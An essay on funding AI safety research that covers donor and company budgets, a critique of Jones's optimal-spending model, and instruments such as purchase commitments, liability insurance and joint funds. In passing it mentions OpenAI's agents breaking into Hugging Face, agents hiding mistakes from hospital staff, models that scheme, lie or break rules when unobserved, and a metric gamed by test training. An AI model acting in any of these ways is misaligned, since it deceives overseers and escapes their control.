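Donors who want to address AI's harms have much less money than the companies do. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that charities once gave hundreds of millions of dollars to build up AI research, mainly at universities, but that companies and venture capitalists now spend billions. Charities have therefore turned to research and safeguards that companies won't fund.

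Some of the money labelled as public-interest AI pays for things other than safety research. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, or about $307,000 each, to help them explore how to use AI in community services, arts and local journalism. This may be worthwhile, but little of it is likely to produce research on how to prevent harm. In November 2026, OpenAI promised $2 million for tools to measure AI's effects on children (*Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*), which is closer to safety research but one-eightieth the size of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

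Venture capital could pay for some safety work, but only where someone will buy the result. Suppose investors put $20 million into a company that makes software to monitor AI agents. If 200 banks each pay $150,000 a year for it, the company takes in $30 million a year and the investors may do well. They would earn nothing from a method anyone could use for free, so we should expect venture capital to favour security, monitoring and testing for business customers. That would still help the rest of the field if it let donors move their money from work that customers will buy.

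The nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI faces the pressure this creates. According to the Chronicle, such a laboratory must either persuade increasingly wary donors or become a for-profit company. As a company, it could raise money from investors, but it would also have a reason to drop research that it can't sell.

Developers' grants can also have a commercial side. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own service, Tinker, to study the safety of models that anyone can download. The company had just released two such models. The research may well help everyone, but it also brings the company users and helps it learn about the kind of model it releases.

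### How much should a society spend?

To judge whether the total is high enough, we need an estimate of the right amount. Jones (2025) tried to work this out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, using the methods that governments use for road safety and pollution. His model treats existential risk as a single chance, some years from now, that AI kills everyone. People can spend part of their income to reduce that risk, and they consume the rest.

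His main example makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and it arrives in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Spending the same again would remove half of what remained.
- A 40-year-old American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
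- People care only about those already alive.

In ten years, the 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones reduces the value of that person's life to $7.5 million. After discounting the future by 1 percent a year, this is worth about 120 years of consumption today. Halving a 1 percent risk is then worth 0.5 percent of that, or 0.6 years of consumption, which Jones calls the willingness to pay.

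He then adjusts for how well spending works. If W is the willingness to pay, *e* is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the risk arrives, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly:

share = W − 1 / (*e* × T)

With the numbers above, this is 0.6 − 1/(0.5 × 10), or 40 percent of GDP. The approximation is accurate only for small amounts, and solving the full equation gives 15.8 percent. Ten years of spending at that rate totals 1.58 times annual GDP and lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

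| Change to the main example | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the 80 percent case, because it takes less money to get most of the benefit. If spending has little effect, the best budget also falls, eventually to zero.

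Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the simulations gave at least 1 percent. A third gave zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

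### A problem with the calculation

The main example fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption. It reduces their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At Jones's own value of 120 years of consumption per life, that reduction is worth only 0.4 of a year, about a quarter of the cost.

The formula appears to contain a units error. Someone who would pay 0.6 of a year's income to remove the risk would pay it once, or about 6 percent of income a year for ten years, but the formula counts 60 percent of income in each of the ten years.

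If the payment is spread over the decade, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero, and a self-interested society should start spending only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Jones's answers for a ten-year wait then apply to risks ten times as high, so the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent.

This weakens Jones's claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies huge spending on selfish grounds, but much of his conclusion still holds. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepts those estimates should still want to spend a large share of GDP on reducing the risk. So should someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent but values one future generation as Jones suggests, for whom the corrected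 figure is about 5 percent of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also reach a high figure, using a different method. They calculate that a social planner who put the risk at 1 percent would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. But that is the most it would be worth paying to be certain of safety, and no spending can guarantee safety. They also assume that advanced AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, so people have an extremely rich future to lose.

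All of these answers depend on how far money can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones chose a wide range of values for this effect because there was no good evidence for a narrower one.

### Why large ratios can mislead

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's figures with an estimate of just over $100 million for global AI safety spending in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. The spending estimate is too low, since Coefficient committed $168 million that year and the companies had their own safety teams.

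Jones also counts lost output as spending, along with research grants. He compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by going out less and working less. Delaying a profitable AI system for a year to make it safer would be spending in the same sense, so a society could spend 1 percent of GDP on reducing the risk while its research budget stayed small.

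Comparing safety spending with total AI spending has a different problem, because most of the total pays for computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an analysis by Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI, which found that computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion, including $8 billion on computing and $200 million on safety research, so that safety gets 2 percent. If the developer spends an extra $20 billion on data centres the next year and raises its safety research to $300 million, the share falls to about 1 percent, although spending on safety research has grown by half.

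The ratio is a poor measure of whether safety research has enough funding, because the need for that research doesn't grow in step with the number of computers. The need may grow as models become more capable, but a data centre that lets twice as many people use the same chatbot doesn't create twice as many unsolved problems in alignment. Developers do, however, have to pay for more monitoring as people use their models more.

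### What another billion dollars would have to achieve

What additional funding would achieve matters more than the ratio. If a government values a life at $10 million, an extra $1 billion for safety research is worth spending if it saves at least 100 lives in expectation. In a population of 340 million Americans, that is equivalent to reducing the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in 10 million. For someone who thinks this chance is 1 percent, the research would need to reduce it by only one part in 34,000.

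Donors have a harder comparison to make, because they can also save lives in other ways. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, the safety research would have to reduce the risk to the world's 8 billion people by 1 in 40,000, about 85 times the government's threshold. That is still a small reduction, but donors can be far more confident about the health charities.

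The field may also have trouble turning money into research quickly. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its work. Suppose the field employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each, and funding rises from $500 million to $1 billion in a year when only 100 more qualified people are available. Doubling the funding would then increase the number of researchers by at most 10 percent.

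Some of the extra money could still be useful, because safety researchers need computing power and Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to ask for more of it. Higher pay can also keep people in the field. EleutherAI researchers have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chronicle. But when a charity and a developer bid for the same safety researcher, the higher salary may change only where that person works.

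Training new researchers takes longer, which is a reason to start before the larger donations arrive. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. If the forecasts are wrong and the new donors never appear, Tuna and Moskovitz may have to support the expanded organisations mostly by themselves.

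## What can draw money toward research with diffuse benefits?

Donors can pay for safety research that earns nothing, but there are few of them. Governments and companies can also change what such research costs or earns. The main options are to lower the cost of the research, pay for good results, charge companies for the harm they do, or get companies to share the cost.

### Grants and tax credits

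A tax credit helps only if the research brings in some money. The test for contaminated food in the earlier example cost $40 million and would have earned the firm $30 million. A 50 percent credit would cut the firm's cost to $20 million and turn a $10 million loss into a $10 million profit. But if a developer spends the same $40 million on a method for catching deceptive AI models and gives the method away, even a 90 percent credit leaves it with a $4 million loss. The Orphan Drug Act's credit had a milder version of this problem in the smallest markets.

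Credits also reward work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends $400 million a year on what the tax authority accepts as safety research, most of it to make its own products more reliable. Because of a 25 percent credit, it spends another $40 million. The government gives up $110 million in tax and gets $40 million of new research. A credit on the increase alone would cost only $10 million, but the developer could claim an increase by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

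A grant can cover the whole cost of research, so it works even when the research earns no revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of DARPA, the American military's research agency, which contributed to the creation of the internet. DARPA now funds a project to translate software from the programming language C into Rust, which rules out a common type of security flaw. Everyone who relies on the software would be slightly safer, but few would pay for the translation. But famous successes like the internet are weak evidence about the average grant, because failures are rarely remembered.

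Donors and governments already use grants more than any other instrument to fund AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* justifies its grants to academics by arguing that commercial incentives are weaker when benefits are "diffuse or long-horizon". Britain's Alignment Project supplements its grants with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and offers to connect researchers with private investors. Investors will want something to sell, so only the grants and computing credits are likely to help research that nobody can charge for.

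Grants usually fail because the funder backs the wrong project. Applicants know more than the funder about their chances of success, and they get the money whether or not the research works.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

A pull incentive puts that risk on the researcher. A prize pays a fixed sum for a result. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that may not exist yet. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) explains that donors pay a premium on the first doses of a vaccine sold to poor countries, and in return the manufacturer agrees to keep supplying it at a lower price.

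The largest test so far concerned pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 the Gates Foundation and the governments of Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia pledged $1.5 billion, according to the *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* from Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped design the scheme, describe how it worked and what followed in *Advance Market Commitments*.

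Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company secured a share of the $1.5 billion fund equal to the share of those doses it committed to supply. GSK and Pfizer each initially committed to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each company to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, on top of the $3.50 price.

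The donors linked the subsidy to capacity for a reason. If they had only subsidized each dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and collected the entire $1.5 billion slowly. A larger factory would only have brought in the same money sooner.

By 2018 nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting the vaccine, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives. At the first contracts' prices, saving a year of healthy life cost about $83, which is extremely cheap.

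But that is the value of the vaccine, and the commitment may have added little to it. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale in 2007, and vaccines covering the poor countries' strains were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid way to tell when the vaccines would have arrived without the $1.5 billion. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But this is a single comparison between two different vaccines, and it concerns production and delivery, so it provides very little evidence on whether a purchase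 promise can bring about new research.

The price is also disputed. Campaigners said that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, called for a critical review because COVAX, the scheme to share out Covid-19 vaccines, drew heavily on the same model. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one manufacturer would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. But they argue that underpaying is the worse mistake. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4 percent risk of driving the manufacturers away, although the figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

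Political incentives also explain why governments may prefer to reward research that is nearly finished. A company with a product close to market has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, while a scientist with an early idea has much less to gain from one. Politicians also want results before they leave office. So a policy meant to help people who can't organise may end up serving a few well-organised companies.

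### Paying for antibiotics by subscription

Doctors should reserve a new antibiotic for infections that resist older drugs, because heavy use breeds resistance to the new drug too. Its benefit is diffuse, since everyone gains from having it available even when it isn't used, but a company that sells it by the dose earns least when doctors use it properly.

In 2022 England's National Health Service began trying a subscription instead, paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics regardless of how much its hospitals used. The fee depends on what the drug is worth to the health service, including its value as a reserve.

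The arrangement removes the reason to oversell, but it is not evidence that subscriptions lead to new drugs, since both antibiotics were already on sale. Ten years at £10 million a year comes to £100 million, a fraction of the cost of developing a drug. Companies would therefore need similar contracts from much larger countries, and each country is tempted to let the others pay.

A subscription might suit safety work that is rarely needed but valuable when it is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to find outside experts in a hurry. A government could pay a yearly fee to keep a team of such experts available, as a town pays firefighters on days without fires. It would be hard to set the fee and to keep the team competent between incidents.

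### How a purchase promise changes the sums

Suppose a company could develop a tool that catches AI agents hiding their mistakes from hospital staff. The research would cost $60 million and have an even chance of success. A working tool would be worth $500 million, mostly to patients, and hospitals would pay $30 million for it. The government promises another $120 million if the tool passes a test and the company lets every hospital use it at a low fixed price.

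| | No promise | Promise of $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if the tool works | $30 million | $150 million |
| Expected revenue | $15 million | $75 million |
| Cost of research | $60 million | $60 million |
| Expected profit | −$45 million | $15 million |

With the promise, the company goes ahead, and society gains an expected $250 million of benefit for $60 million of research. The smallest promise that would let the company break even is $90 million. The government would pay that half the time, so its expected cost is $45 million, the same as the grant it would need to offer.

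The promise has an advantage over a grant when the company knows something the government doesn't. A company that privately put its chance of success at one in ten would take a grant for the full $60 million. But at those odds the promise brings its expected revenue to only $15 million, so it would stay away.

The promise works badly if someone has nearly finished such a tool. A rival that needed only another $10 million to complete one, with the same even chance of success, would spend it for the $15 million it expected from hospitals, so the $120 million would be a windfall.

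### What could a buyer of AI safety specify?

Vaccine donors could specify which strains a vaccine had to cover and then count the doses. Some AI safety work is nearly as easy to specify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run with the US government to build AI systems that secure critical software. Organisers of such a contest can plant flaws in a program and count how many each system finds and repairs.

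A buyer could try the same approach with deception. It could train 200 models, give half of them a secret habit of lying about their work, and promise to pay for a detector that catches at least 95 of the 100 lying models and wrongly flags no more than two of the others. The test is precise and the buyer can run it, but it can't settle whether a habit that researchers put into a model on purpose resembles one that develops by accident, which is the kind the buyer is worried about.

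Nobody can write a purchase contract for the hardest problems, because a government that wants a method for controlling a far more capable future model can't test the method on that model, and a standard written for today's models may be useless in two years. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes purchase commitments in the form of "programmable bounties" for research by AI scientists. Automatic payment would make the promise to pay more believable, but it suits only results that a computer can check.

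Vaccine donors had another safeguard that would work poorly for AI safety research. Poor countries had to pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues say this is an important test for distant targets, since a country won't contribute to a vaccine that meets the specification but is no use to it. A buyer of AI safety tools could likewise make developers pay part of the price. But a developer will pay only for what helps it, so the requirement would exclude research whose benefits go to everyone else.

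### Liability

Liability combines many small losses into one large cost for the developer. Suppose an AI agent has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that costs 50 million people $40 each. Few people would sue over $40, but a class action or a regulator can recover the combined $2 billion. The developer then has an expected loss of $100 million, so a $30 million precaution that halves the risk saves it $50 million, whereas without liability the precaution would save it nothing.

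This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company owns. If a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage, the expected harm is $200 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, so it will turn down a $100 million precaution that would remove the risk.

Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the law makes the developer insure itself for the full $20 billion, an insurer has to charge at least $200 million. The insurer can offer to drop almost all of that charge if the developer takes the precaution, and the developer will then take the precaution. The insurer must be able to check that the developer has done so. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium either way and has less reason to be careful than before it was insured, a problem economists call moral hazard.

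### When would insurers fund safety research?

Insurers have sometimes funded research themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 analysis by Cristian Trout, notes that American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article, which also covers cases where regulation by insurance failed.

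Competition is one reason insurers can fail to fund safety research. If an insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival can offer those customers a cheaper policy. The same spillover discourages AI developers from funding such research. Trout therefore expects more research from an insurer with no competitors, and the most from a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He also argues that insurers take more care over a few enormous policies than over many small ones, because learning from accidents would cost them too much.

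Nuclear power is his main example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators realised that one careless plant could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and later a mutual insurer that admits only institute members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The industry policed itself unusually well afterwards, though federal regulators could still revoke a licence. But a conventional insurer already covered the operators' liability at the time of the accident, so insurance alone was evidently not enough.

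For frontier AI, Trout recommends an insurance mandate that covers only the few leading developers and only catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover, including for disasters that insurers normally exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. He would also bar developers from using insurers that they individually own, because those insurers would have no independent reason to restrain them. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy might cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects no offers much above $500 million. Beyond that, the developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government could force insurers to share the risk.

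A mutual would in effect be a compulsory joint research project. Its members couldn't free ride, and it would gain from any finding that made all of them safer. Trout thinks it would support work on controlling untrustworthy models and on testing for dangerous abilities. He doesn't expect it to fund the most exploratory research, such as entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' current products.

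He worries less than many people about companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause. He puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft could pay from its own resources, and thinks the race for customers and the spillovers from research distort developers' choices more. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but the worst harms feared from AI are far larger. No insurer can cover them, and nobody could file a claim after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Insurance could reduce such risks only indirectly, if precautions against smaller disasters also help prevent the largest.

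The worst failure is for an insurer to reduce claims without reducing harm. For example, lawyers hired by cyber insurers have sometimes helped companies hide damaging information. The liability rule affects this risk. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, which courts often judge by the industry's usual practice. An insurer with no competitors then has a reason to keep industry standards low, and may avoid research that would raise them. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so preventing accidents becomes the better way to save money.

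### Joint funding by developers

Developers can also pool money voluntarily, since there are few enough of them to form what Olson called an intermediate group. But in making an agreement, they would consider only their own gains. If a method cost $50 million and saved each of four developers $10 million, they would not fund it, even if it was worth billions to the public.

The fund the AI companies have set up is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of "$10 million+" that began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors. Even if the four companies had supplied all of a $10 million fund, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 16 times that $10 million.

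The money has gone to useful shared research. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, including one to the nonprofit Apollo Research for monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). But the fund has lost some of its independence. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, which is the developers' own association, has managed the fund since.

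Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may reach a larger agreement. They hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are modelling it on the American body through which stockbrokers regulate themselves. The new body would resemble the nuclear operators' institute, except that the institute has a government regulator behind it.

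### Would antitrust law get in the way?

Agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, whatever the motive. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, arguing that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the companies wanting to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

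Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

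The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts that November (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that a group of professional engineers lost after defending their ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe buildings.

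Paying jointly for research is legally much safer for companies than agreeing to slow down. It needn't affect anyone's prices or release dates, and since 1984 a US statute has required courts to judge joint research ventures by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Some legal uncertainty remains for projects in between, such as testing one another's unreleased models. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm from this uncertainty is that companies never start some projects. It cites the 2025 evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models. Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

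So antitrust law is a poor explanation for the size of the joint fund. Nothing in the lawsuit would stop the four companies from giving more money to independent researchers. The lawsuit does threaten an agreement on the pace of development, which may matter more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a scenario in which three developers racing one another have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Requiring each to raise the share of its computing that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent cuts that chance to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on research into more capable models cuts it to 4.1 percent. The difference between these results depends heavily on the assumption that five times as much computing speeds up safety research by only about 60 percent, which nobody has measured.

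### Earlier measures of safety

A promise to buy a product is worth little to a company that must wait ten years to prove it has earned the money. Cancer researchers shortened the wait by measuring blood cells instead of survival. Safety researchers could look for similar early indicators, such as how often a model breaks a rule when it seems to be unobserved. An insurer could use the same indicator to set premiums.

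Paying for the indicator gives people a reason to improve it by any means available. Suppose a prize pays $1 million for each percentage point by which a team reduces a model's rate of lying on a test. One team spends $8 million finding out why the model lies and cuts the rate by 10 points, on the test and everywhere else. Another spends $2 million training the model to answer that kind of test question honestly, and cuts the measured rate by 20 points without changing the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The first team makes a profit of $2 million and the second makes $18 million.

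A buyer can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. It can also hold back part of the payment until the method has worked in real use for a few years, as the vaccine donors did by paying only for doses that countries bought. But delaying payment brings back part of the delay the indicator was meant to remove.

The better remedy is to find out which indicators predict real behaviour, and this is one aim of Schmidt Sciences' grants. This research will probably need grants, as the Framingham Heart Study did, and the other instruments can't rely on an indicator until somebody has done the research.

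### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Who pays | What someone must be able to measure | Risk of a windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and donors | The promise of a project before it starts | Low if the researchers have no other funder |
| Tax credits | Taxpayers | Which spending counts as safety research | High, since product safety work may qualify |
| Prizes and purchase promises | Governments and donors, if the research succeeds | Whether the result meets a standard written in advance | High for research that is nearly finished |
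| Subscriptions | Governments | The value of having something ready for use | High for products already on sale |
| Liability and insurance | Developers, and customers through higher prices | The harm and who caused it; for insurance, also its likelihood | Low |
| Joint funding | Developers | What each company has contributed | Moderate, since companies may cut their own research in return |

### Should governments leave the direction of research alone?

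A government that tries to redirect research may make it worse. As Bryan and Lemus argued, it can't observe the inventions companies would otherwise have made, and officials will hear most from companies that are close to finishing something. Rules that take years to write may also reward an outdated idea of safety. Private donors, who can change their minds quickly, were paying for research on controlling misaligned models before the companies had published anything on it.

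Markets also deal with some problems without help. Trout finds little reason to require companies to insure against small, frequent accidents such as false answers, because customers already punish companies for them and several insurers have begun to cover them. A subsidy aimed at these risks would mostly pay for work already under way.

This is a good argument against badly specified prizes and tax credits for product safety. It is much weaker for harms to outsiders, where no customer complains and the only alternative to a government's judgement is the judgement of a few rich donors.

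Relying on donors still involves the government. American tax deductions can cover roughly a third of a rich person's gift, so taxpayers already help to fund whatever safety research donors choose. A government that distrusted its own judgement could go further and match donors' grants. This would increase the amount of research without officials having to choose any of it, but it would also double the weight of the donors' opinions.
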